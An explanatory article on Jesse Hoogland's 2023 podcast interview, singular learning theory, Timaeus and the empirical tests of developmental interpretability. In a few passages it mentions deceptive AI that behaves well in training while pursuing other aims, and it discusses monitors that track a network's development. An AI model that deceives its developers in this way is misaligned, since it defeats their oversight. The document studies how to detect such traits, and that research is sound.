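# Jesse Hoogland on The Inside View: the bet on singular learning theory and the founding of Timaeus

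## The interview and how Hoogland came to it

Jesse Hoogland is a researcher in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Hoogland applies singular learning theory (SLT), a mathematical theory of learning that Sumio Watanabe developed in Japan, to the neural networks behind modern AI. On 6 July 2023 Michaël Trazzi published a conversation with Hoogland on the podcast *The Inside View*. In October 2023 Hoogland and several colleagues announced Timaeus, a nonprofit that pursues this work on SLT, and the interview is an early spoken account of the reasoning behind its research. According to Hoogland and the other founders, Timaeus's leaders joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team in June 2026 to start a larger nonprofit, Resolution.

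In *About*, Trazzi says the podcast's name comes from forecasting, where someone with an inside view predicts from the details of the problem at hand and someone with an outside view predicts from how similar cases turned out. Guests explain their inside views about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The format gives them room to lay out a theory but doesn't include an opponent. In the episode notes for *The Inside View*, Trazzi also lists Hoogland among the podcast's paying supporters, so the questions are likely to be friendly.

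### Neural networks, training and alignment

A neural network is a program that turns an input (such as a sentence) into an output (such as a guess at the next word) through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Developers start with random weights, then adjust them to gradually reduce the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its data.

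The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It takes a small random sample of the data, works out for each parameter whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss on that sample, and moves all the parameters slightly in the helpful direction. With w for the parameters and L for the loss on the sample, one step is

w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

Here the gradient, ∇L, points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and η sets the step size. Training repeats this step very many times.

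If a network had only two parameters, you could draw its loss as a landscape, with the parameters as map coordinates and the loss as height. Training would then be a walk downhill. In *Embryology of AI*, a June 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hoogland and the mathematician Daniel Murfet described the real landscape as jagged and full of singularities, places where a network's internals can change without affecting its behaviour.

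The resulting network works, though nobody designed its internal workings. Interpretability research tries to explain what such a network computes internally. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend for it, and Hoogland sees the two as closely connected. In 2026 he told the physicist Stephen Hsu, host of the podcast *Manifold*, that developers do not directly control what a system is motivated to do. Its goals and abilities both develop from the training data, and many different internal solutions can produce the same behaviour on that data. Two networks could therefore perform identically on every test but behave differently in a situation the data never contained.

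Current methods do not obviously close this gap. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most modern alignment techniques work by changing the distribution of training data. If so, they shape the network's internal structure only indirectly, and anyone who wants assurance about that structure has to find out how the data produces it.

### From physics to AI safety

Hoogland spent a few early years in the Netherlands, grew up in the United States, and returned to Amsterdam to study, finishing a master's in theoretical physics in 2021. Hoogland had chosen physics over AI at the last minute because it seemed to keep more options open. By Hsu's recollection, which Hoogland did not correct, the two theses still dealt with Boltzmann machines and neural networks. A Boltzmann machine is a network that assigns an energy to each of its possible states and treats low-energy states as more probable,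 much as physicists do for the atoms in a magnet, a subject that also came up in the interview with Trazzi. Hoogland told Hsu that the idea of studying learning with the tools of physics came from the student, not the professors.

Hoogland's worry about AI had started earlier but stayed in the background. In 2015 Hoogland read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines smarter than people, and concluded that somebody should work on the problem but that there was plenty of time. Hoogland, who had co-founded a health-technology start-up to automate the path of patients through weight-loss surgery, spent about a year on it after the master's. Then the first AI coding assistants appeared, and Hoogland began to think there was little time left. Hoogland described to Hsu a slowly rising dread and a feeling that the whole future was collapsing onto a single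 axis, because if transformative AI was coming soon, every other career led to the same place. The start-up no longer seemed worth the effort. Besides Bostrom, the writers who had shaped Hoogland's thinking were Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, all well known on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place.

Hubinger became Hoogland's mentor at MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced researchers. Hoogland joined its third round (MATS 3.0) in the winter of 2022–23, then its extension (3.1). According to MATS's profile of him, *Jesse Hoogland*, the round supported 58 fellows with 17 mentors. It ran for six weeks online and then two months in person in Berkeley, with study groups, weekly short talks and coaching for fellows who got stuck. Hubinger's stream dealt with deceptive AI, meaning systems that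 might behave well in training while pursuing something else. Good behaviour in tests is no evidence against that kind of failure, so researchers have a strong reason to look inside the network.

According to MATS, Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training in this period. Hoogland says "there's life pre-MATS and life post-MATS", and told Hsu that almost everyone from the round still works in the field in some capacity. The first remark comes from a page where MATS features Hoogland as a successful alumnus, and the second is an impression rather than a count. The remarks are good evidence of the fellowship's effect on Hoogland but weak evidence of its effect on a typical fellow.

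By the summer of 2023 Hoogland was a research assistant in David Krueger's lab at the University of Cambridge. Krueger had been an earlier guest on *The Inside View*. On the podcast, Trazzi said the lab worked on aligning deep learning systems and that Krueger was famous for having no alignment agenda as such, instead trying to let his seven PhD students drive their own research. Such a lab would have been an easy place to pursue an unusual theory. Hoogland had by then written an introduction to SLT for LessWrong and was helping to organise a conference on it.

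That conference took place in Berkeley from 19 June to 1 July 2023. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, announced a first week of tutorials, streamed live from the Topos Institute, and a second week of research talks at the Rose Garden Inn. Lin described Watanabe's decades of work connecting algebraic geometry (the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations) with statistical learning theory as highly relevant to understanding large neural networks. The summit introduced this pure mathematics to people worried about AI, few of whom were likely to know it.

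### What the episode covers

Trazzi introduced Hoogland as someone who had organised a workshop in Berkeley the week before, so they probably recorded the interview in the first days of July. The episode is short by the podcast's standards. Its last chapter begins at 41 minutes, whereas the conversation with Krueger ran past two hours and forty minutes. Trazzi was trying to publish a video every day that month, which may explain the shorter length.

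After an introduction, a chapter of under two and a half minutes covers Hoogland's own story and probability of "doom", and the next part, about as long, covers how Hoogland got into SLT. Later, in 2026, Hoogland gave Hsu a figure of 10 to 90 per cent for doom, which included extinction, the survival of a small remnant, or a humanity that lives on but never reaches its potential. That range excludes only near-certainty in either direction, so the argument Hoogland gave with it is more informative. Hoogland argued that if AI progresses very fast, it will destabilise the world before anyone understands how goals get into these systems, and then we cannot rule out the extreme outcomes. Hoogland named the speed of progress as the biggest point of disagreement with people outside the field, and granted that most technologies have arrived more slowly than their promoters expected.

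The interview turned next to the theory, just before the nine-minute mark. Hoogland called SLT "something like the thermodynamics of learning" and said that people had only recently begun to see its relevance to alignment. The intuition was that two networks with quite different weights can implement exactly the same function.

Trazzi then asked whether the theory predicts anything. Hoogland said it predicts phase transitions, which are sudden changes in the kind of computation a network performs as it trains. But much of SLT concerns Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability for every possible setting of the parameters and revises all of them as data arrive. SGD instead adjusts a single setting step by step to reduce the loss, and Hoogland acknowledged that applying the theory to SGD still needed work. This matters a good deal for the argument because the networks that worry safety researchers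 are all trained with SGD or something close to it.

The next five minutes or so cover why such transitions matter. One chapter mentions grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its training examples starts to get new ones right after much further training. Hoogland's main reason was safety. A dangerous capability or misaligned value might become fixed and hard to remove once a network has acquired it, so researchers need to know when it first appears.

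Hoogland drew a second reason from physics. A hot magnet has no overall magnetisation. When it cools below the Curie temperature, it acquires a north and a south pole, and a tiny disturbance at that moment is enough to determine which way they point. Hoogland suggested that a transition in training might briefly offer similar control. Trazzi asked whether slightly different weights could then make the difference between a deceptive model and an honest one. Hoogland replied, "This is speculative", and gave a more concrete example from the AI company Anthropic, which had studied small networks that have to compress their data and that settle on one of several possible solutions at a transition.

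The caution was justified. A very small push can choose between a magnet's two directions because they are physically equivalent. A push could decide between honesty and deception in the same way only if both lowered the loss about equally well at the moment of the transition. They might, because many internal solutions fit the same data, but neither the magnet nor the small networks show that they do.

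The longest part of the episode, nearly twelve minutes, covers interpretability and Hoogland's plans for it. Hoogland assumed that people can largely understand what goes on inside neural networks, but argued that reading everything off a network at one moment in time would still be intractable. Hoogland proposed developmental interpretability, in which researchers watch each concept and skill as it forms so that they know where to look. LessWrong's *Developmental Interpretability* gives its aim as tools for detecting, locating, interpreting and preventing the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) set out the agenda in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* six days after the episode.

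One chapter in this part of the interview is titled "Why Jesse Is Bullish On Interpretability". Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and was also one of Trazzi's guests in 2023, has since become less hopeful about the wider field. In July 2025 he described interpretability to Robert Wiblin as one useful tool among many, and no longer as a way to reverse-engineer a network completely. Nanda's change of mind is more relevant to Hoogland's opening assumption than to the case for watching networks develop, which was a response to the difficulty of taking finished networks apart.

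In its last ten minutes, the interview returns to the small networks and SLT, and covers whether current models are creative or can reason. It ends with a discussion of connecting alignment with other disciplines and advice on where to learn more.

The episode has no chapter on founding an organisation. Hoogland and colleagues had been planning Timaeus since June 2023 but did not announce it until October. Trazzi's list of episodes up to April 2024 includes no second conversation with Hoogland. Hoogland's reasons for starting an organisation so soon after a fellowship come from other interviews and writings.

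In the episode, Hoogland makes a bet about science. He claims that important structure in a neural network forms in sudden steps during training, that SLT can help researchers find those steps, and that following them is a more workable way to catch a dangerous network than examining it after training. In July 2023, it was an open question whether any of this would hold for large networks trained by SGD.

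## Singular learning theory: what it says about neural networks

Hoogland's point that different weights can give the same function is an easier introduction to SLT than the comparison with thermodynamics, because two parameters are enough to illustrate it.

### Measuring how many settings work

The model f(x) = abx, with parameters a and b, is roughly the smallest two-layer network. The first layer multiplies the input by a, and the second multiplies the result by b. The function depends only on the product ab, so the settings (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−1, −6) all give f(x) = 6x, as does every other point on the curve ab = 6. If the right answer is f(x) = 0, the settings that give it form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. Everywhere else on these lines, you can move in only one direction without changing the function. At the origin you can move in either of two directions,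 but not both at once.

Much of classical statistics assumes that this never happens. A model is regular if different parameters always give different functions and every small change in the parameters has a detectable effect, and singular otherwise. Some of the reasons neural networks are singular are fairly dull. In many networks, for example, you can double the weights going into a neuron, halve the weights coming out, and get the same function. Murfet, whom Filan interviewed in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, was more interested in freedom that varies from place to place, as it does at the crossing above. Different kinds of solution leave different amounts of freedom, and SLT is largely about how that affects learning.

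Watanabe's measure of this freedom is the learning coefficient, λ. Take all the settings whose loss is within ε of the best possible, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks like

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that adds a slowly changing logarithmic factor. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings do nearly as well as the best one. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023), halving an already small error takes about λ more bits of information to specify a good enough setting.

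Suppose the loss is a² + b², a round bowl. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Now suppose the loss is a²b², which is what f(x) = abx gives (up to a constant) when the right answer is zero. Levine (2026) also uses this case in *Math for AI Safety*. On the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, the settings within ε of the minimum form a cross around the lines a = 0 and b = 0, with area 2√ε (2 + log 1/ε). So λ = 1/2, with one logarithmic factor. At ε = 0.01, the disc covers 0.8 per cent of the square and the cross covers 33 per cent. At ε = 0.0001, the figures are 0.008 per cent and 5.6 per cent.

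In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, so it depends only on the number of parameters. In a singular model it can be far lower. Murfet gave Filan the example of a model with ten parameters whose loss near the minimum is a sum of only eight squares, so λ is 4 instead of 5. This is why people who use SLT treat λ as a model's effective complexity.

### The free energy formula and a phase transition

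Watanabe's main theorem concerns Bayesian learning. As data arrive, a Bayesian learner multiplies each setting's probability by the probability that the setting gives to the data. If the loss L is the average negative logarithm of that probability, then n examples multiply a setting's weight by e^(−nL). Adding up the weights over a whole region of settings and taking minus the logarithm gives the region's free energy:

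F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the lowest loss in the region, λ is the region's learning coefficient, and the logarithm is natural. The region with the lowest free energy contains most of the posterior, which is the learner's probability distribution after seeing the data.

The second term comes from the volume. After n examples, settings whose loss exceeds the region's best by much more than 1/n have lost nearly all their weight. The remaining volume is roughly (1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm is λ log n. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) gives the full formula, which also subtracts (m − 1) log log n and includes a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

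In thermodynamics, free energy is a tradeoff between the energy of a state and the number of ways of arranging it. In singular learning theory, loss takes the place of energy, and the volume of good settings takes the place of the number of arrangements. Adding data works like cooling, since it gives the loss more weight.

Suppose there are two regions. Region A is simple and slightly inaccurate, with L = 0.10 and λ = 2. Region B is more accurate but more complex, with L = 0.09 and λ = 10.

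| Examples (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Region with most of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 159.1 | A |
| 7,090 | 726.7 | 726.8 | about even |
| 20,000 | 2,019.8 | 1,899.0 | B |

The two are equal when 0.01n = 8 log n, at about n = 7,090. Below that point A's simplicity outweighs its extra loss, but with more examples the posterior favours B because it is more accurate. This change, called a Bayesian phase transition, is abrupt because the posterior depends on the exponential of the free energy. If these two regions hold all the probability, the posterior goes from 90 per cent on A to 90 per cent on B within about 500 examples, although neither region has changed.

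The exact position of the switch is less certain than the switch itself. If the bounded remainders of the two regions differed by 10, the crossover would move by about 1,100 examples. Murfet warned Filan that, since nobody knows all these smaller terms, they could in principle prevent the jumps in real systems. Also, n is the number of examples the posterior is based on, not the number of training steps, so experiments have to determine whether ordinary training has similar jumps.

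### Estimating λ in a trained network

Calculating λ exactly requires advanced algebraic geometry, and nobody can do it for most networks. Researchers instead estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), the same quantity restricted to the neighbourhood of one parameter setting, usually the one training produced.

Lau and colleagues start at the trained network and take many small random steps around it. Each step combines an ordinary gradient step on a small batch of data, some added noise, and a gentle pull back towards the starting point. This method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). They average the loss over the settings the sampler visits and compute

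LLC ≈ (n / log n) × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)

With n = 1,000,000 examples, n/log n is about 72,400. If the loss rises by 0.001 on average, the estimate is about 72.

A bowl-shaped loss shows why this works. The method weakens the pull of the data by a factor of log n, so the sampler can move more freely. Each direction in which the loss curves upwards then adds log n/2n to the average loss, however steep the curve is. Multiplying by n/log n turns each such direction into 1/2, so d of them give d/2, the right answer for a regular model. Flat directions add nothing. In singular models the loss is not a bowl, but *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) cites a theorem of Watanabe's that the estimate is still right on average in the limit of large n, provided that the samples come from the posterior.

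Murfet told Filan that he had been extremely pessimistic about ever estimating the learning coefficient, λ, for networks with a hundred million parameters, because nobody can sample accurately from the posterior of a large network. The first good test used deep linear networks. Their layers only multiply by matrices, so they can compute nothing that a single layer can't, but their loss landscapes are highly singular. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had already worked out the learning coefficients of these networks, and Lau and colleagues found that their estimates matched Aoyagi's values in networks of up to 100 million parameters.

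In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had scaled the method to models with billions of parameters. A few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements even in large models, which Timaeus called "a remarkable empirical fact". It had not yet shown that the method would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Consistent measurements can also still be inaccurate, because a sampler that always misses the same directions will repeat the same error.

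Hitchcock and Hoogland ran a stricter test of accuracy. The earlier test had compared each estimate with the lowest λ among all of a network's perfect solutions, which is only a lower bound on the value at a given solution. They instead constructed solutions whose exact LLC they could calculate and tried five samplers on them. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones, which matter most in SLT. In large networks, many of its runs also broke down numerically at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero. RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts the step size for each parameter, did best overall, though it overestimated the LLC at typical solutions. It also ranked solutions by complexity more reliably, and it failed obviously when badly tuned, while plain SGLD could return a plausible wrong number.

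No theorem yet explains why any of these samplers work. Hitchcock and Hoogland showed that the standard guarantees rest on assumptions that are false even for deep linear networks. Language models have no exact values to check the estimates against, and Murfet told Filan that the absolute numbers for them are most likely wrong. He had more confidence in changes in the LLC over training. That seems a reasonable way to read the measurements, and the changes are what one needs to study how a network develops.

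### From Bayesian learning to SGD

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, thought Hoogland and colleagues' SLT-based research agenda was one of the most interesting in the field, but that the theory was missing two pieces. The first is the relation between Bayesian learning and SGD. Ideal Bayesian learning requires too much computation for a large network. Kosoy suggested extending SLT to a method that computers can run, perhaps a sampling method that approaches the Bayesian answer over time, and looking for a geometric quantity that determines how long it takes.

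Hoogland had given Trazzi the same caveat about SGD, and Murfet told Filan that the step from Bayesian jumps to stages in training had no rigorous justification. But Joar Skalse, one of SLT's main critics, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that SGD behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice. A commenter objected that small networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise their examples even though they could learn the general rule. Skalse replied that the memorising solution has some posterior probability, so it should sometimes appear. Settling this would require comparing how often that solution appears with its posterior probability.

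Some indirect evidence suggests that SGD favours solutions with a low λ. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different settings of SGD. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower estimated LLC and higher accuracy on new images, even though the training loss fell to zero in nearly every run. The true LLC of such a network is unknown, so the estimates are mainly useful for comparing runs.

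The mathematics has progressed more slowly. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that an earlier attempt to relate SGD to Bayesian learning assumed that every minimum is an ordinary bowl, but the minima in neural networks are degenerate. Larsson (2026) gives the best partial answer so far in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*. Larsson studied an idealised SGD with very small steps and equal noise in every direction, starting from parameters that already have zero loss. The noise moves the parameters among zero-loss solutions, and Larsson's analysis indicates that they drift towards more singular ones, with a pull that becomes extremely strong close to them.

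The loss a²b² shows how this can happen. Suppose training has reached the line b = 0 at some large value of a. Noise keeps knocking b away from zero, and the loss pushes it back. The valley around the line is narrow where a is large and wide where a is small, so the fluctuations in b push a towards zero on average, with a strength of about 1/a. By Larsson's rough calculation, the parameters slide along the line until they reach the crossing, which is the most singular point, and stay there, even though no Bayesian learner is involved.

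Larsson did not prove that the full process converges to this limit, and the noise in real SGD is not equal in all directions. The results also require the loss to be analytic, a strong form of smoothness that rules out networks with the popular ReLU activation. Skalse had raised a similar worry with the loss min(|a|, |b|), which also has two crossing lines of perfect solutions but has a sharp crease instead of a smooth valley, so the crossing is not favored. A month after Larsson, Levine still called it a central open question whether SLT's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

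### Does SLT explain why networks generalise?

A large network can fit its training data in many ways, most of which would do badly on new data, yet training usually finds one that does well. A result in SLT seems to explain this. As *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) summarises it, the leading term of a Bayesian learner's error on new data is λ/n. A network with an enormous number of parameters can therefore do well on new data if its λ is low.

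Skalse thought this explained very little, because a function with a low λ need not be simple. Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 parameters, in which the coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two, and so on down to the constant term, which is a product of five. Given the single data point (1, 1), the sensible guess is f(x) = 1. But Skalse argued that f(x) = x⁴ has the lowest λ, because setting the other coefficients to zero leaves so many parameters free to vary.

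The example isn't quite right as it stands. λ is 5/2 whichever of these functions is the true one, and x⁴ has only a higher multiplicity, which gives it a much weaker advantage than a lower λ would. The argument works if the model is changed to f(x) = ax⁴ + b³, where the function x⁴ has λ = 2/3 and the constant function 1 has λ = 1. A Bayesian learner with this model would lean towards the more complicated function, and every theorem of SLT would still hold.

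Murfet accepted the general point in the comments. He replied that λ measures how hard it is to pin down a function using a particular model's parameters, not how simple the function is in itself. He then separated two questions. The first is how models with too many parameters can generalise at all. He thought SLT came close to answering this, apart from some technical conditions and the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD. The second is why neural networks in particular do generalise on real data. On this, SLT had only a few results about specific kinds of network, such as Aoyagi's on deep linear ones, and Murfet said they were far from an answer. Skalse said this was exactly the criticism.

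Murfet also conceded that some writing about SLT on LessWrong had misled people, and that he had met people at the Berkeley meeting who believed the second question was solved. Hoogland had written one of the posts under discussion, and claimed in its title that neural networks generalise "because of this one weird trick". Murfet called the title clickbait but defended the text, which listed many obstacles.

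Skalse also objected that SLT describes what happens with unlimited data, where classical theory already shows that any reasonable learner does well. The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob similarly argued in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that with finite data, the errors in SLT's approximation could grow exponentially with something like the number of parameters. Murfet replied to Skalse that only experiments can show whether the approximation is good enough. It had worked surprisingly well in toy models with little data, and he left open whether it would for large language models.

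Kosoy's second missing piece is close to Skalse's main complaint. Kosoy wanted to know what sets neural networks apart from other singular models, and suggested that the answer might be a link between their λ and some independent measure of simplicity. Troiani and Murfet have since proved one such link using the Solomonoff distribution, which gives a string of data a probability by adding up all the programs that print it, with short programs counting for more. The length of the best code for the data under this distribution is at most nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a constant for describing the model. This ties λ to a notion of simplicity that does not depend on any one model. But the result is only an upper bound and holds for a very broad class of computable models, so it doesn't show why neural networks would do better than a badly chosen polynomial.

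*Programs as Singularities* (2025) places Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer, in a continuous space of parameters. It shows that the learning coefficient of a machine that corrects its own errors as it runs has an upper limit. In this setting, the geometry reflects how the program works inside, but nobody has shown the same for a trained language model.

Murfet told Skalse that for now he valued SLT for understanding phase transitions and emergent structure rather than for explaining generalisation. Skalse agreed that the theory would probably be useful for understanding those phenomena.

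## The case for studying how networks develop, and its tests

The argument Hoogland gave Trazzi rests on five claims:

1. People can largely understand what a neural network computes.
2. Watching structure form is easier than examining the finished network.
3. Enough of the important structure forms in phase transitions.
4. Researchers can detect those transitions.
5. Detecting them lets developers catch or prevent a dangerous trait, such as deception, before it becomes fixed.

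### Why phase transitions

In their July 2023 agenda, Hoogland and colleagues adopted the claim about phase transitions as their working hypothesis. They thought that enough of what a network learns appears this way, though not all of it, for transitions to be a useful guide to its internal structure. The alignment researcher John Wentworth commented that this understated the case. Between transitions a network changes slowly, so people watching its behaviour can see where it is heading and have time to react. Extrapolation fails at a transition, so safety researchers most need a warning there.

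More speculatively, Hoogland hoped for control as well as warning, by analogy with a magnet at its Curie temperature. Neighbouring atoms in a magnet tend to line up, while heat disorders them. Near the Curie temperature, these effects are so closely balanced that even a very weak outside field can strongly affect the magnetisation. Physicists call the change in magnetisation for a small change in the field the susceptibility. Susceptibility later became one of the group's main measurements for neural networks.

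The agenda also listed four ways it could fail. Transitions might be too infrequent, with a few large structures forming suddenly and nearly everything else forming gradually. They might be too frequent, with no good way to pick out the ones that matter. They might be too large, each involving so much of the network that researchers have to interpret all of it again. Or the structures might be too isolated from each other for researchers to understand the final model by studying them.

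In the discussion under Timaeus's October 2023 announcement, a researcher speaking for the organisation also said that the large transitions might be easy to see without new theory, while the ones that matter for alignment might be so small that finding them would take too much computing. Kosoy was not convinced that phase transitions should be the central object of study, because SLT might explain generalisation with or without them.

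### Finished networks and growing ones

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) gives a good idea of how much of a network people can currently understand. Ji, Wang and Sun studied how Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, closes nested brackets. The task has a known algorithm, which is to keep a list of open brackets and close the most recent one. They assigned roles to 26 of the network's 144 components by switching off parts of it and measuring how its predictions changed.

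Their account held up fairly well. When they kept only the information they had identified in the outputs of 24 components, the model retained 76 per cent of its preference for the right bracket over a wrong one. Erasing the information about which brackets were open cut accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while erasing the same amount of random information made little difference. So people can explain much of one simple skill, which this model has only partly learned, but that is far from understanding most of the model.

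Ji and colleagues found this circuit with ordinary interpretability methods, without using the geometry of the loss. Finding one circuit does not refute Hoogland's claim that such methods could not build up a complete picture of a network. The proposed alternative, watching the network develop, was not new. The agenda credits Naomi Saphra with much the same idea, repeating any analysis of a finished model at several earlier checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training). In the comments, Hoogland said the main difference was the emphasis on phase transitions as SLT describes them. There could therefore be good reason to study checkpoints even if the case for SLT fails.

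The most encouraging example came in 2024, when researchers at Timaeus and the University of Melbourne refined the LLC to measure one part of a network at a time. They applied it to a two-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) built only from attention heads, which move information between words. During training, the heads took on increasingly distinct roles. By tracking them, the researchers found a previously unidentified circuit that handles multigrams, which are common sequences of several tokens (words or pieces of words). The experiment shows that studying a network's development can help find circuits, but not that it is easier than searching the finished network, because it did not compare the two approaches.

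### Are S-shaped loss curves phase transitions?

A commenter on the Timaeus announcement asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur in training networks larger than toy models. The usual example is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once, an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears. When these heads form, the loss often falls slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. The commenter doubted that this S-shape had anything to do with a phase transition in the physicist's sense, and suggested a simpler explanation, that a circuit has several parts that are useful only together.

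The model f(x) = abx shows how that works. Suppose the right answer is f(x) = x, the loss is (1 − ab)²/2, and a and b start out equal and small. Each parameter learns at a rate proportional to the other, so with very small steps the product p = ab grows according to

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

Starting from p = 0.0001, the product takes 3.5 units of training time to reach 0.1 and only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. This looks like a sudden breakthrough, although the same smooth rule applies throughout.

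One of the researchers replied that the term covered two things, dynamical transitions and the Bayesian phase transitions that SLT predicts. In a dynamical transition, SGD spends some time near one critical point of the loss (where the slope is zero) and then moves to another. The simple model does this, since a = b = 0 is a critical point. The two kinds of transition need not coincide, but SLT provides a way to check whether a Bayesian transition underlies a dynamical one. Given enough data, the main requirement is that the later solution, which has the lower loss, also has the higher LLC. Otherwise it would be both more accurate and simpler, and the posterior would not favor the earlier solution first. Researchers can estimate both LLCs and compare them.

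The researcher conceded in reply that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in networks larger than toy models, but was reasonably confident that they exist. If the later solution has a higher LLC, the proposed test shows that a Bayesian learner would switch from one solution to the other at some point, but SGD could still have moved between them for unrelated reasons.

### Stages in small networks

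The first thorough check used Anthropic's toy model of superposition, in which a network has to store more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the two-dimensional case, where regular polygons describe many of the solutions. They derived the critical points mathematically and found that SGD moved from solutions with high loss and a low LLC to solutions with lower loss and a higher LLC. In its first progress report, in February 2024, Timaeus said that the LLC detected these transitions and that they appeared to be phase transitions in SLT's sense.

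Hoogland and colleagues (2024) then studied two small transformers. One was a language model with 3 million parameters. The other had 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression, predicting the output for a new input from example pairs of inputs and outputs. The researchers estimated the LLC throughout training and used changes in its curve to divide training into stages. In the language model, the stages lined up with learning common word pairs, then longer phrases, then the parts of the induction circuit. Some transitions were "hidden", meaning the researchers found them by looking for changes in structure and geometry.

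Not all of these transitions were fast when measured in training steps, so the team began to call them developmental stages, a term borrowed from biology. This preserved the idea that learning has distinct periods but weakened Hoogland's claim to Trazzi, which was about sudden changes. It also affects Wentworth's argument, because people may have time to react to a stage that takes thousands of steps, provided they can see it. The main reason to measure the LLC is then that important changes, sudden or gradual, may not show in a network's behaviour.

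Timaeus concluded that it had validated the agenda's basic premises and now expected enough important structure to form in stages. This was a generous reading of the experiments, which showed that stages exist in two small transformers and that some match recognisable skills. The experiments did not measure what share of a network's important structure forms in stages, the subject of the first item on the failure list.

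Whether learning looks sudden also depends on what researchers measure. *Position* (2026), which argues for a science of training dynamics, cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues in which a smooth overall loss curve hid abrupt breakthroughs in individual skills until the researchers split the loss by type of example. But *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that behaviour can look more abrupt than the changes inside the network. In that study, changes in the geometry of the loss for a particular concept tended to come before the largest improvements in behaviour.

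That would help answer a question Mikhail Samin asked in 2023, which was whether researchers could see a transition coming. Murfet replied that performance lags behind the underlying change and that the learning coefficient had given an earlier signal in the toy model. He did not know whether it was early enough to catch a structure when it started to form. The newer results suggest that some early signal exists for the concepts tested, which the toy model could not show.

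### Detecting structure in larger models

An LLC curve can show that something changed but not what. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Inference*, introduced a more detailed measurement, borrowed from the physics of magnets. They sample many parameter settings near the trained network, as they would to estimate the LLC. For each setting they record a quantity φ that describes one component of the network, and the loss ℓ on a particular piece of text. The susceptibility is

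χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where L is the average loss and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. By a standard result in statistical physics, χ gives the response of φ to a slight increase in that text's share of the data. Nobody has to retrain the network to find out. In a transformer with 3 million parameters, susceptibilities picked out the induction circuit and the repeated patterns it handles.

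*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) turned these measurements into maps where nearby points are tokens the network handles similarly. The maps developed in much the same way in four training runs with different random starts. This supports the hope behind the agenda that networks, like mouse embryos, develop in a common pattern, although all four runs trained versions of one small model.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and grouped them into 510 clusters, such as sentence openings, exponents in mathematics and commas in lists of email addresses. They compared the clusters with the features found by sparse autoencoders, the standard tool for splitting a network's activity into separate concepts. Half of the clusters had a matching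 feature in a related model.

Gordon and colleagues also checked larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found that the clusters from the small model still held together, which suggests that they are not quirks of a tiny network. But the researchers did not look for new clusters in the larger models, so the result does not show that spectroscopy rivals sparse autoencoders on billion-parameter models. A match for half the clusters is evidence that the two methods overlap, not that they perform equally well.

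Ji and colleagues, who were not part of Timaeus, ran the most demanding test at this scale. They used LLC estimates to measure the geometry of all 144 components of Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints, and compared these with how much the model's predictions changed when they removed each component. At the end of training, the two measures ranked the components similarly, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

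The results over the course of training were also mixed. Changes in the total curvature of the loss around a component tracked changes in its importance, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was still 0.50 when the component's importance was replaced with the median across the whole model, so most of the agreement came from a shared trend. A second measure, which counts the directions the data constrain and is conceptually closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component. But its changes had a correlation of only 0.09 with changes in importance for the components of the bracket circuit. Once a component has formed, it apparently grows by acting more strongly along directions it already uses, which doesn't increase the count. A monitor based on such a count might therefore detect a new mechanism when it forms but miss its later growth.

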